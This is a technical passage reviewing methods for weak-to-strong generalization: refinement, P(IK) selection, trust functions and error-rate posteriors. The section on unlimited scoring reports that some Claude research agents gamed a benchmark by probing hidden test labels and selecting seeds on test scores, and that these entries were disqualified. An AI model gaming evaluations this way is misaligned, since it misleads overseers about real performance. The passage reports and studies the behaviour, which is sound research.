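P(answer | examples, question) = Σₖ P(answer | question, k) P(k | examples, question)

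Here k indexes the concepts. The weak supervisor uses the right concept but carries it out badly. The strong model can carry out every concept well but doesn't use the right one by default. Refinement uses the weak labels only to identify the right concept.

Suppose the strong model initially gives the pirate concept a probability of 5%, and each weak answer is five times as likely under that concept as under the ordinary one. The probability rises to 57% after two examples and 99% after five. If the supervisor is so poor that each answer is only twice as likely under the pirate concept, the probability is only 63% after five examples.

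For a linear version of this model, Somerstep and colleagues prove a bound on the student's error that, up to constant factors, is

dσ² / n + R e^(−mρ)

The first term is the usual error from learning from n refined labels, where d is the number of features and σ² is the noise in the strong model's answers. The second is the error from inferring the wrong concept from m examples. R is the initial odds against the right concept, 19 in the pirate example, and ρ is smaller for worse supervisors. So the supervisor's mistakes mean the strong model needs more examples to identify the concept, but with enough examples it still does.

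This requires the weak answers to resemble the right concept more than any other. The theorem assumes that the supervisor's errors are unrelated to the other concepts and that the strong model treats the examples as independent. If the strong model also has a concept for misinformed pirates, Falcon's answers may fit that concept better, and adding examples would then make the results worse. This seems to be what happened with the flawed biographies.

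### Why mixing and refinement leave an error

In the same model, mixing the two sources does not work. Suppose the ideal answer is (1, 0), where the first number measures how far it follows the right concept and the second how far it follows another. The weak supervisor gives (0.7, 0), which has the right concept but is too faint, and the strong model's default is (0.2, 0.8). A blend with share α for the strong model is

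(0.7 − 0.5α, 0.8α)

Raising α moves both numbers away from the ideal, so the best choice is α = 0, which leaves an error of 0.3 however many examples there are. With other numbers, some blending can be worthwhile, but the assumptions of Somerstep and colleagues rule out opposite errors that cancel exactly. If the supervisor's errors are purely random, plain training on the weak labels converges on the truth, but more slowly than training on true labels.

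*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, proves that refinement also leaves an error. It makes these assumptions:

- The strong model already answers as it should under each concept, and only the proportions of the concepts need to change.
- The weak supervisor's answers under a given concept differ from what the strong model expects of it, so the strong model can't allow for the supervisor's bias.
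- Nobody observes the concepts, or the correct answers for the new task.
- The answers follow a mixture of a known mathematical form.

Under these assumptions, each concept's share of the refined labels equals the probability that the strong model infers it. If the right concept is always "pirate" but the model infers it with probability 63%, then 37% of the refined labels follow the ordinary concept. A student that fits these labels perfectly learns the same proportions, and more training questions don't help.

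This is compatible with the earlier theorem, in which the error from a wrong concept shrinks as each prompt includes more examples. With a fixed number of examples, a wrong concept keeps some probability unless the examples are impossible under it. The error is irreducible in the sense that more training questions can't remove it.

Correcting one answer at a time has a similar limit. It works well when the weak answer looks very different from what the strong model would expect under every wrong concept, but badly when the supervisor's flaws also make the answer look different from what the model would expect under the right one.

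### A procedure that avoids the error

The paper also describes an idealized procedure that does converge on the right answers:

1. Separate the strong model's answers into concepts, and learn how it answers under each.
2. Separate the weak labels into concepts, and estimate how common each one is.
3. Match each concept in the weak labels to the strong model's most similar concept.
4. Combine the strong model's way of answering with the proportions from the weak labels.

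In refinement, the model infers the concept from only a few examples each time. The idealized procedure uses all the weak labels at once, so its estimate of the proportions keeps improving. For this to work, the data must be sufficient to distinguish the concepts, and each concept in the weak labels must be closer to its true counterpart than to any other. Convergence can also be slow. In one regression case, the error bound shrinks roughly as the inverse eighth root of the number of examples, so halving it takes about 256 times as much data.

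The researchers tried a simple version on the pirate task with GPT-4o-mini. They sorted the strong model's answers into clusters and fine-tuned the model on the cluster most similar to the weak answers. This transferred the persona without reducing accuracy. Training on the weak answers reduced accuracy, while in-context refinement preserved accuracy but didn't fully transfer the persona.

The test favours the procedure because the test assumes that the strong model's answers already include the desired persona, and a persona is easy to recognize. Good and bad solutions to a mathematics problem don't form such obvious clusters. The paper acknowledges that its procedure may be impractical for mathematical reasoning and presents the procedure as evidence that better methods are possible.

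### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem doesn't cover the strong model's own mistakes. It assumes that once the model has the right concept, its answers are as good as they need to be. On a true-or-false question, the model may understand exactly what the prompt asks and still get the fact wrong. In the same paper, GPT-3.5 Turbo did better on GSM8K after training on GPT-4o's solutions than after refinement. That gap doesn't measure the error in the theorem, because GPT-4o is also better at mathematics.

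The theorem also does not show that weak training is always a poor choice. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyses a student that has already learned a hard skill in pretraining and needs an easier, specialized one from its supervisor. Training on imperfect weak labels can add the easy skill without erasing the hard one, though too much training can make the student forget the hard skill. Under the results on pseudolabel correction, weak training can also succeed when the classes are well separated. Somerstep and colleagues note that their model has continuous outputs, which lack this separation.

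Whether weak training helps may therefore depend on what the student lacks. Llama 2 70B needed only a few examples of the format to solve many GSM8K problems, and training on thousands of weak solutions mostly added errors. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) uses students that have had no training in long chains of reasoning. It fine-tunes them directly on a weaker model's reasoning, even when the final answer is wrong, on the premise that the structure of the reasoning is useful in itself.

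Refinement also faces practical objections. *Trust Functions* (2026) counts it among methods that are effective but often need repeated queries or several stages of training. *Strong Empowered and Aligned Weak Mastered Annotation for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* argues that making the strong model the final corrector is risky. In the setting that motivates this research, developers use a weak supervisor because they can't yet rely on the strong model to do what they want. Refinement lets that model rewrite its own training labels, and an accuracy test on known answers may miss changes that the supervisor would have rejected.

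## Deciding example by example whose label to use

A more cautious way to use the strong model's answers is to keep them only on questions it probably gets right. A fixed α can't do this, because it gives the student the same share of the target whether the student knows the answer or is guessing. Suppose that on a particular true-or-false question the student is right with probability s and the supervisor with probability r, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the odds that the student is the one who is right are

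s(1 − r) / (r(1 − s))

These odds favour the student whenever s is greater than r. The ideal rule therefore compares the two models' reliability on each question, but most methods estimate reliability for only one model.

### The selective method

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* estimates the student's reliability. It trains the strong model to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, an idea it takes from Kadavath and colleagues. The procedure is:

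1. Have the strong model answer questions from another dataset that has true labels. Mark each question "know" if the answer is right and "don't know" if it is wrong.
2. Add an output layer to the strong model and train the whole model to predict these marks.
3. Score each weakly labelled question. If P(IK) is above 0.8, use the student's own answer as the label.
4. Otherwise keep the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.
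5. Fine-tune the student on the resulting labels, at the same time as step 2 and with equal weight.

Apart from the adjustment in step 4, this is a blend in which α is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. The adjusted label is

0.9w + 0.1 Σⱼ aⱼlⱼ

where lⱼ is the label of question j in the same batch, which is either the student's own answer or a weak label, depending on P(IK). The weights aⱼ add up to 1 and are larger for more similar questions:

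aⱼ = exp(v·vⱼ / 0.1) / Σₖ exp(v·vₖ / 0.1)

Here v is the list of numbers that represents the question in the student's last layer, and the product v·vⱼ is large when two questions have similar representations. Since the neighbours contribute only a tenth of the label, they can move it across 0.5 only if the weak label w is between about 0.44 and 0.56, so a confident weak label stays on the same side of 0.5 even if every similar question has the opposite label.

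The threshold is also fixed at 0.8, regardless of how accurate the supervisor is. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-2 is right 65% of the time and Qwen-1.8B 84%. If P(IK) is calibrated, a student answer with a score of 0.75 is probably better than GPT-2's label, but the method rejects it. With Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, the method accepts a student answer with a score of 0.81, although the weak label is more reliable on average.

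### Results and the failure on BoolQ

The experiments used Qwen-14B as the student and either GPT-2 or Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor. The test datasets were SciQ, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and CosmosQA (commonsense understanding of short texts). The P(IK) classifier was trained on ARC, which, like SciQ, contains science questions. The table gives PGR in percent. The reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon losses use other measures of distance from the weak label.

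| Method | GPT-2: SciQ | GPT-2: BoolQ | GPT-2: CosmosQA | Qwen-1.8B: SciQ | Qwen-1.8B: BoolQ | Qwen-1.8B: CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 46 | 4 | 21 | 45 | 18 | 21 |
| Confidence loss | 61 | −11 | 27 | 59 | 33 | 21 |
| Product loss | 59 | −16 | 28 | 58 | 32 | 36 |
| Adaptive loss | 32 | −8 | 3 | 60 | 26 | 9 |
| Reverse KL loss | 48 | 6 | 31 | 50 | 34 | 31 |
| Jensen–Shannon loss | 53 | 4 | 21 | 52 | 40 | 26 |
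| Selective method | 65 | 15 | 35 | 71 | 41 | 45 |

The selective method came first in every column, though sometimes narrowly. On BoolQ with Qwen-1.8B, its accuracy was 83.39%, against 83.33% for the Jensen–Shannon loss.

With GPT-2 supervising on BoolQ, the confidence, product and adaptive losses, which all put the student's current prediction into the target, left the student worse than its supervisor. Label accuracy alone can't explain this, because GPT-2's labels were about as accurate on SciQ, where the confidence loss helped. The student's own accuracy after training on those labels may be a better explanation. Plain fine-tuning reached 78% accuracy on SciQ but only 66% on BoolQ, so the confidence loss had many more wrong predictions to reinforce on BoolQ. The selective method avoids some of this by using the student's answer only when P(IK) is high.

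### How much of the gain comes from choosing labels

The selective method had an advantage over the other methods in the table, because it also trained on information from ARC's true labels. If we know a model's answer to a true-or-false question and whether it was right, we know the true answer. An ablation, in which the researchers removed parts of the method, shows how much this helped. These are PGR figures with Qwen-1.8B as supervisor:

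| Version | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 45 | 18 | 21 |
| Smoothing only | 63 | 31 | 21 |
| P(IK) training, but all weak labels kept | 64 | 33 | 30 |
| P(IK) training and selection, no smoothing | 67 | 38 | 38 |
| Full method | 71 | 41 | 45 |

Training the classifier alongside the student, without using its scores to choose labels, produced about three quarters of the full gain on SciQ and two thirds on BoolQ. Using the scores to choose labels then added about 3 points of PGR on SciQ, 5 on BoolQ and 8 on CosmosQA, each equivalent to less than one percentage point of accuracy. Selection therefore seems to help, but much of the improvement over plain fine-tuning may come from the extra training on ARC. A student trained directly on ARC's true answers would be a stronger baseline, especially for SciQ, since ARC and SciQ both contain science questions.

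Smoothing alone had a surprisingly large effect on SciQ, given that it moves each label by at most 0.1. The 18 points of PGR correspond to 1.8 points of accuracy, because the gap between Qwen-1.8B and the ceiling is less than 10 points.

The classifier's training dataset mattered less. On SciQ, the student reached 90.7% with a classifier trained on CosmosQA, 90.6% with ARC, and 89.8% with WinoGrande, a set of commonsense puzzles about ambiguous sentences. Plain fine-tuning reached 88.1%.

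### Predicting knowledge on unfamiliar questions

The task itself has only weak labels. If the classifier were trained on whether the student's answers match those labels, it would learn to predict agreement with the supervisor and would reject the student's answers when the two disagree, so it could not help choose between them. The method therefore depends on a classifier trained on one dataset working on another.

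The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that the classifier gives a higher score to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Guessing gives 50%. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports these results for Qwen-14B:

| Test questions | Classifier trained on the same dataset | Classifier trained on ARC |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 92% | 89% |
| BoolQ | 85% | 79% |
| CosmosQA | 88% | 80% |
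| WinoGrande | 73% | 64% |
| GSM8K | 69% | 48% |

Transfer was worst on WinoGrande and GSM8K, which were also the hardest datasets for the model. This is a problem because people would have true labels for tasks they can check and would need the classifier for harder ones. On GSM8K, the ARC classifier's scores are no help in deciding which of the student's answers to trust.

Simpler classifiers have the same weakness. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's activations between reading a question and answering it. They subtracted the average activations for questions it answered incorrectly from the average for those it answered correctly, and scored new questions by how far their activations lay in the resulting direction. A direction learned from trivia questions predicted whether the model would correctly name the country a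 city is in, with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.88, but reached only 0.50 to 0.60 on GSM8K. As few as 160 labelled questions were enough for good performance, so the shortage of labels is less of an obstacle than the difference between tasks.

A classifier trained on a narrow dataset can do worse than chance on another. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained classifiers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and got AUROCs of 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, a test for made-up answers. A method that relied on such a classifier would tend to choose the student's label where the student is wrong. A classifier trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, so the signal was present. Training on several datasets together improved transfer to new ones by 23 to 42 points in three instruction-tuned models. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reports that small neural networks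 trained on trivia transferred better than linear classifiers in most of its tests, with AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.74.

These classifiers may mainly detect hard questions. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that a Qwen and a Llama model, shown only the question, predicted about equally well whether the Qwen model would answer it correctly, and the same held for Llama's answers. If P(IK) mostly measures difficulty, the selective method uses the weaker model's labels for the hardest questions, where many of those labels are probably guesses too. Dropping those questions might then work as well as keeping their weak labels.

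### When the student is confidently wrong

A high P(IK) does the most harm when the student assigns high probability to a wrong answer. The method then discards the weak label entirely, even if it is right, and also uses the wrong answer as a neighbour when smoothing similar questions.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested whether correctness classifiers can catch such mistakes. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered each question eight times. For questions with both right and wrong answers, Lu picked one of each and asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct. Lu then tested the classifiers on cases where the model confidently endorsed a wrong answer or confidently rejected a right one.

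Lu then built a classifier from the average difference in activations between right and wrong answers to mathematics problems and used it to score answers to questions about film actors, and vice versa. A measure of correctness should score right answers that the model had rejected above wrong answers that it had endorsed. In all eight combinations of model and direction of transfer, the classifier more often scored the wrong answers higher, doing so in 57% to 87% of comparisons, even though it was trained on true labels and not on the model's judgments of its answers. On the new subject, the classifier therefore mostly tracked the model's belief about whether an answer was right.

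The test uses cases chosen because belief and truth conflict, so it doesn't measure how common such cases are. It also covers only linear classifiers, while the selective method trains the whole model. Still, a good AUROC on ordinary questions, where a model's beliefs are usually right, can't show that P(IK) would detect a confident misconception.

### Setting the weight from the student's confidence

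The student's own confidence is available without a classifier or any true labels. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, used it to replace the fixed α in the confidence loss with a separate weight, β, for each image. They wanted to give the student more weight when its probabilities were close to its hardened answer. The formula printed in the paper is

β = exp(Lₛ) / (exp(Lₛ) + exp(L_w))

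where Lₛ is the student's cross-entropy against its own hardened answer and L_w is its cross-entropy against the supervisor's. If the student gives probability c to its own answer and d to the supervisor's, these are −ln c and −ln d, and the formula simplifies to

β = d / (c + d)

The student's share, β, never exceeds 0.5, and it does the opposite of what the researchers intended. On a true-or-false question where the two models disagree, β equals 1 − c, where c is the student's confidence, so the share is 0.4 when the student is 60% sure and 0.01 when it is 99% sure. Suppose the weak label is 0.9 and the student leans towards "false". If β is treated as a constant at each step, training on that example alone brings the student's prediction to 0.47, however sure it was at the start. Putting a minus sign in front of each cross-entropy would make β equal c in a disagreement, as intended. The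 code may differ from the printed formula.

When training used only weak labels, the loss beat the confidence loss on images by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points for five pairs of networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. It did much worse on text, where it scored below plain fine-tuning in four of the six columns of the PGR table above. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* also tested it on text classification, and plain fine-tuning was more accurate in all seven settings, by 0.2 to 0.8 points.

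In the same paper, RAVEN did better with one weight per supervisor than with a separate weight for each supervisor on each example. In principle the separate weights could do at least as well, since each supervisor's weight could be the same on every example, so the researchers attribute the result to the difficulty of learning them.

### Filtering by the supervisor's confidence

The alternative is to estimate the supervisor's reliability and drop doubtful weak labels. Burns and colleagues tried this by training the student on only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class where the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were very poor, around 60% accurate, but stopped helping when they were around 70% to 80% accurate. The supervisors' labels were typically well calibrated, so poor confidence estimates don't explain this limit.

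Filtering leaves less training data, and the remaining examples are easier, so the student may not learn to answer hard questions even if the labels are correct. In a separate chess experiment, Burns and colleagues trained models on easy puzzles with true labels. The models improved on the average puzzle, but their performance on hard puzzles stayed the same or fell slightly.

Whether a cleaner set of weak labels helps also depends on how many true labels are available. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) trained image classifiers on tissue samples using a few true labels and many weak ones. Filtering by confidence kept about half of the weak labels and raised their accuracy from 72.8% to 83.6%. The filter lowered the classifier's AUROC by 0.005 to 0.007 when there were 20 or fewer true labels, and raised it by 0.01 to 0.03 when there were 50 or more. According to the paper, the amount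 of data matters most when true labels are scarce, and bias in the weak labels matters more once there are enough true labels.

A supervisor that generates text may also show uncertainty by giving different answers to the same question. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) uses this variation to filter labels. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* samples ten solutions per problem and keeps the most common answer if enough solutions reach it. With Llama 3 8B Instruct supervising Llama 3 70B on GSM8K, this raised accuracy from 75.2% to 80.3%.

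A strict filter again removed hard problems. On MATH, raising the threshold lowered the average difficulty from 3.48 to 2.66 on a scale of 1 to 5, and the share of counting and probability problems fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. Adding back some of the discarded problems with the fine-tuned student's answers raised GSM8K accuracy further to 81.5%, above the ceiling from training on true solutions. The procedure uses the supervisor's label where the supervisor is consistent, the student's where only the student is, and no label where neither is. It needs no true labels, but it can't detect an error that a model makes consistently.

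### Trust functions

*Trust Functions* replaces the supervisor's stated confidence with a learned score. A small neural network takes the supervisor's internal activations at the end of its answer and predicts whether the answer is right. The researchers train the network on a dataset with true labels, use it to score the weak labels on the target task, and fine-tune the student on the highest-scoring ones. The method resembles P(IK), but it scores the supervisor's answers, and it discards doubtful labels without replacing them.

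The general-knowledge scores in the table are averages over five multiple-choice datasets. The trust function for those tasks was trained on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. All figures are the student's test accuracy in percent.

| Task, supervisor and student | Before training | Random weak labels | Most confident weak labels | Most trusted weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
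| General knowledge, OLMo2 1B and 13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| General knowledge, Qwen3 0.6B and 14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3 1.7B and 4B | 10.9 | 19.6 | 20.7 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| Chess, OLMo2 1B and 13B | 0.0 | 38.3 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess, Qwen3 0.6B and 14B | 0.0 | 38.1 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

Students trained on the trusted labels did nearly as well as those trained on true labels in most of these rows, and better in chess with the Qwen models. The chess supervisor solved only 6.9% of puzzles, but about 95% of the moves that the filter kept were correct. Replacing the wrong moves with the official answers slightly lowered the student's accuracy, to 43.6%, so most of the gain over ordinary true labels came from which puzzles the filter chose. Random weak labels with the same mix of difficulty gave only 35.9%, so the filter's preference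 for easier puzzles doesn't explain the result.

Every method in the comparison trained on the same number of examples, so the figures don't reflect the disadvantage of discarding data. In practice, someone without a filter could train on all the weak labels. The general-knowledge scores may also be inflated. On OpenBookQA, the trust function separated right from wrong labels perfectly for both supervisors, which is surprising for such small models. The researchers used chess to study why the method works because they were concerned about contamination, meaning that benchmark questions may have appeared in the pretraining data.

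Like P(IK), trust functions transfer best between similar tasks. They worked when trained on one multiple-choice dataset and applied to another, but did worse when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess.

A small labelled sample from the target task can at least show whether the scores still work. The researchers use it to set the threshold. If n examples in the sample score above a threshold and a fraction e of them are wrong, the true error rate above that threshold is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

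e + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

If 1% of 200 such examples are wrong and δ = 0.05, the limit is 9.7%. In the paper's test, keeping this limit below 10% meant using only 16.1% of the weak labels.

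## Estimating the supervisor's error rates and computing a posterior label

Trust functions score each weak label and discard the doubtful ones, which still carry some information. Bayes' rule lets us use that information. The prompted prediction serves as the prior, the probability of "true" before seeing the weak label. We estimate the supervisor's error rates, use them and the weak label to update the prior, and train the student on the resulting posterior, so we don't have to choose α.

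### Updating a prompted prediction

Suppose the supervisor gives hard labels. Two numbers then describe its errors. The true-positive rate, a, is the probability that it labels a question "true" when the answer is true. The false-positive rate, b, is the probability that it does so when the answer is false. If the prompted prediction is p and the weak label is "true", the posterior is

t = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

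With p = 0.3, a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, the posterior for a weak "true" is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.21), or 0.53. For a weak "false", 1 − a and 1 − b replace a and b, and the posterior is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.49), or 0.11. If the supervisor is uninformative, a equals b, so they cancel and the posterior stays at 0.3 for either label.

On the log-odds scale, a weak "true" adds ln(a / b) to the prior, and a weak "false" adds ln((1 − a) / (1 − b)). The product blend is the simplest case, where the added term is the weak label's own log-odds. With the rates above, a weak "true" adds 0.98 and a weak "false" adds −1.25, so "false" is the stronger evidence. A weak "false" can overturn any prior below 0.78, and a weak "true" can overturn any prior above 0.27. To give the same targets at p = 0.3, an arithmetic blend would need an α of 0.67 for a weak "true" and 0.36 for a weak "false".

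### Error rates without an answer key

The usual way to estimate error rates without true answers comes from medical statistics. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often individual observers made mistakes in patients' records when the true response was unavailable. It uses expectation–maximization (EM), which alternates between estimating the true answers from the labels and current error rates, and re-estimating the error rates from those answers.

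Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, added a classifier whose prediction serves as the prior. They wanted to train software to recognize cancer in medical images using radiologists' opinions, because only a biopsy gives the true answer. Each round has three steps:

1. Combine the classifier's prediction for each image with the radiologists' labels, using Bayes' rule, to get a posterior t.
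2. Re-estimate each radiologist's true-positive rate as the share of images labelled "cancer", counting each image with weight t. Do the same for the false-positive rate with weight 1 − t.
3. Retrain the classifier with the posteriors as soft targets.

The procedure starts from a majority vote and repeats until the estimates settle, though a different starting point might lead to a better solution. It assumes that a radiologist's error rates are the same for every image, and that radiologists err independently given the true answer. Raykar and colleagues concede that neither assumption is quite true, because some radiologists are better at spotting particular kinds of lesion and nearly all recognize an advanced cancer.

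### When each question has only one label

The standard method of Dawid and Skene fails when each question has only one label, as is usual in weak-to-strong training. The method starts from a majority vote, which with one label is the label itself, so the estimated error rates start at zero and never change. In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) instead train a model on the raw labels and estimate the error rates by treating its predictions as the true answers. They then compute posteriors and retrain the model. This works if the model fits correct labels well and wrong ones badly, because a labeller who guesses will then disagree with it more often than a careful one.

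Khetan and colleagues had many labellers to compare. With a single supervisor, everything depends on the student's predictions. Suppose the supervisor labels 45% of questions "true". It might be perfect, with 45% of the answers true. It might have the error rates in the example above, with 30% of the answers true, or it might be guessing. To tell these apart, we can look at how the weak labels vary with p. If p is calibrated, the error rates are constant, and the two models err independently given the answer, the share of weak "true" labels at a given p is

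b + (a − b)p

If this share is 35% where p = 0.1 and 75% where p = 0.9, then a = 0.8 and b = 0.3.

When the student is overconfident, the formula underestimates the supervisor's accuracy. Suppose the supervisor is right 90% of the time on both true and false answers. Suppose also that only 70% of answers are true where the student gives a probability of 0.9, and 30% are true where it gives 0.1. The supervisor then labels 66% of the first group and 34% of the second "true". The formula gives a = 0.7 and b = 0.3, so the supervisor appears to be right only 70% of the time.

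Error rates that vary from example to example are even harder to estimate. In *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) note that such rates are unidentifiable, meaning different rates fit the same data equally well. They therefore assume that similar examples have similar error rates. *InstanT* (2023) proves that three informative labels per example are necessary and sufficient to identify the rates. Weak-to-strong training has one label per example, or two if we count the prompted prediction.

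Extra labels from other language models may not solve this, because models share training data and can make the same mistakes. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that, without assumptions about how errors depend on each other, the labels alone are consistent with any fraction of answers being true, from 0 to 1. Outside information narrows the range, but often not by much. Suppose a checked sample shows that the supervisor labels at least 80% of true answers "true" and at least 70% of false ones "false". If it labels 45% of all answers "true", the paper's bounds put the actual share of true answers between 21% and 56%.

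### Prompts as noisy labellers

We can also get more labels by asking the student several questions about each example. Smith, Fries and colleagues (2022) did this in *Language Models in the Loop* to detect spam in YouTube comments. Besides asking whether a comment is spam, we can ask whether it tells the reader to do something or mentions the writer's own channel. A "yes" counted as a vote for spam, and a "no" could count as an abstention. A statistical model in the tradition of Dawid and Skene then estimated each question's accuracy from the pattern of votes, without true labels, and combined the votes into a soft target for training a smaller classifier.

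The accuracy of T0++, an 11-billion-parameter model, on YouTube comments rose from 58.7% with a single direct prompt to 92.0% with the combined prompts. T0++ also improved on the other two tasks, detecting spam in text messages and identifying married couples in news text. Three InstructGPT models improved consistently only on the YouTube data, and on the other tasks the combined prompts often did worse than the direct one. The errors T0++ made were less correlated across prompts, which probably helped. The prompts also contained human knowledge, since Smith and colleagues translated them from rules that people had written after studying the data.

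Rewording a question to the same model adds less information than an independent label would. *Ask Me Anything* (2022) found that different prompts to one model gave highly correlated answers, and that the best and worst prompts in a set differed in accuracy by around 10 percentage points. Its method for combining the answers therefore estimates how the prompts depend on each other as well as how accurate each one is.

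Even models from different companies overlap a great deal. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate to each other. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the effective number of independent votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here the error correlation φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. On one dataset, all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. By the same formula, six wordings of one prompt with an error correlation of 0.8 would be equivalent to 1.2 independent votes.

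Accuracy-weighted voting and the Dawid-Skene method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even when Kohli gave both methods the true labels. *CARE* (2026) instead models the shared causes of judges' errors, and Kohli credits it with reducing aggregation error by up to 25%.

### The EM Posterior method

A posterior label was among the more successful ideas in the *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* study, in which Wen and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents look for better ways to train on weak labels. The agents worked in parallel in separate computing environments and shared results and code. Their main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. The test included preference datasets that neither model had trained on.

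The agents raised PGR from the human baseline of 0.23 to 0.97 in a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Giving each agent a different starting direction helped. Without one, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas, such as self-training, though they still reached almost three times the human baseline.

The agents' "EM Posterior" method had a PGR of 0.78. In this task, "true" means that reply A is better than reply B. The method works as follows:

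1. Prompt the frozen student with several templates, showing the two replies in both orders. Three templates give six log-odds for each example.
2. Record four features of the example: the supervisor's confidence, the mean of the log-odds, their standard deviation, and whether the mean points the same way as the weak label.
3. Fit an error model in which a and b depend on these features, choosing its coefficients to make the observed weak labels as likely as possible.
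4. Compute the posterior, with the prior taken from the log-odds. Then adjust it to be sharper where it is confident and softer where it is uncertain.
5. Fine-tune the student on the posteriors, refit the error model using the student's new predictions, and recompute the posteriors. Do this twice.

The error model in step 3 gives each example its own rates:

a(x) = σ(u·x + u₀), b(x) = σ(v·x + v₀)

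Here x is the list of features, u and v are lists of coefficients, u₀ and v₀ are constants, and σ converts log-odds into a probability. The true answer is unknown, so the fit accounts for both possibilities by giving a weak label of "true" a probability of pa(x) + (1 − p)b(x).

Using both orders cancels any constant preference for the reply that comes first. Averaging the six log-odds instead of summing them avoids counting much of the same evidence six times.

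The error model is supposed to predict the weak label, but one of its features is whether that label agrees with the student. Combined with which way the student leans, this feature determines the label exactly. The formula only adds up weighted features, so it can't fully exploit this. Still, the fitted a and b may not be error rates in the strict sense, in which case the posterior lacks its usual justification.

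Other methods did about as well without modelling errors. One, with a PGR of 0.75, kept the half of the examples whose weak labels best matched the student's internal representations and certain other criteria. Another, with a PGR of 0.93, compared the weak labels with the predictions of a classifier fitted to the student's activations without labels. It gave very little weight to examples where the two disagreed, without deciding which was right. Wen and colleagues remark that modelling the probability that a label is correct may sound elegant but do worse in practice than simple self-distillation.

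### Tests on other tasks and a larger model

The researchers applied two of the agents' methods, developed on chat preferences, to checking mathematics solutions and computer code, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. According to Anthropic, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other had 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's zero-shot predictions, which were much weaker on code. Wen and colleagues don't name this method, but EM Posterior also relies heavily on the student's zero-shot predictions.

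They also tried EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. Anthropic's summary describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies the method tested as the EM-based one. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Wen and colleagues blame the prior, because the model's prompted preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. When p is 0.5, the formula gives a posterior of a / (a + b), or 0.73 with the rates used earlier, for a weak "true" and 0.22 for a weak "false". The targets become softer, but every label stays on the same side of 0.5. The researchers had asked the model only for a one-token choice between A and B. They suspect that letting it reason first might have produced a more useful prior, but they did not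 test this.

### What unlimited scoring does to the figures

With no limit on submissions, the agents also used test-set scores to guide their search. Some agents learned the true labels of the five examples they were least sure of by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether PGR rose. In other cases, agents trained with many random seeds, kept the model that scored best, and used it to train the next one. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries that gamed the set-up. Limiting submissions didn't help unless the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

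Even when the scores are used honestly, the winning method's score is inflated. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a follow-up on other safety problems, Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out that the best of roughly 150 noisy scores is biased upwards. If the noise in each score had a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 150 equally good methods would score about 0.13 too high. That error couldn't explain the difference between 0.23 and 0.78, but it could easily reverse the order of 0.75 and 0.78. In the follow-up, the researchers kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. For the original study, the results on mathematics and code are better evidence than the chat scores, because the agents developed the two methods on chat preferences.

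### When the prior is confidently wrong

EM Posterior is most vulnerable when the student is confidently wrong about a whole group of questions. Take 100 similar questions whose true answer is "false". The student gives each a probability of 0.95, while the supervisor correctly labels 90 of them "false" and mislabels the other ten. If the error model can give this group its own rates, the best fit satisfies

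0.95a + 0.05b = 0.10

Since b can't be negative, a is at most 0.105. The fit therefore implies that the supervisor misses about nine in ten true answers, even though it was right on 90 of the 100 questions. The posterior for the 90 correct labels is between 0.94 and 1.

Retraining doesn't fix this. If the fit reproduces the observed share of weak labels in a group, the posteriors average exactly to the prior, here 0.95. A student that learns one answer for the whole group therefore predicts 0.95 again, and further rounds change nothing.

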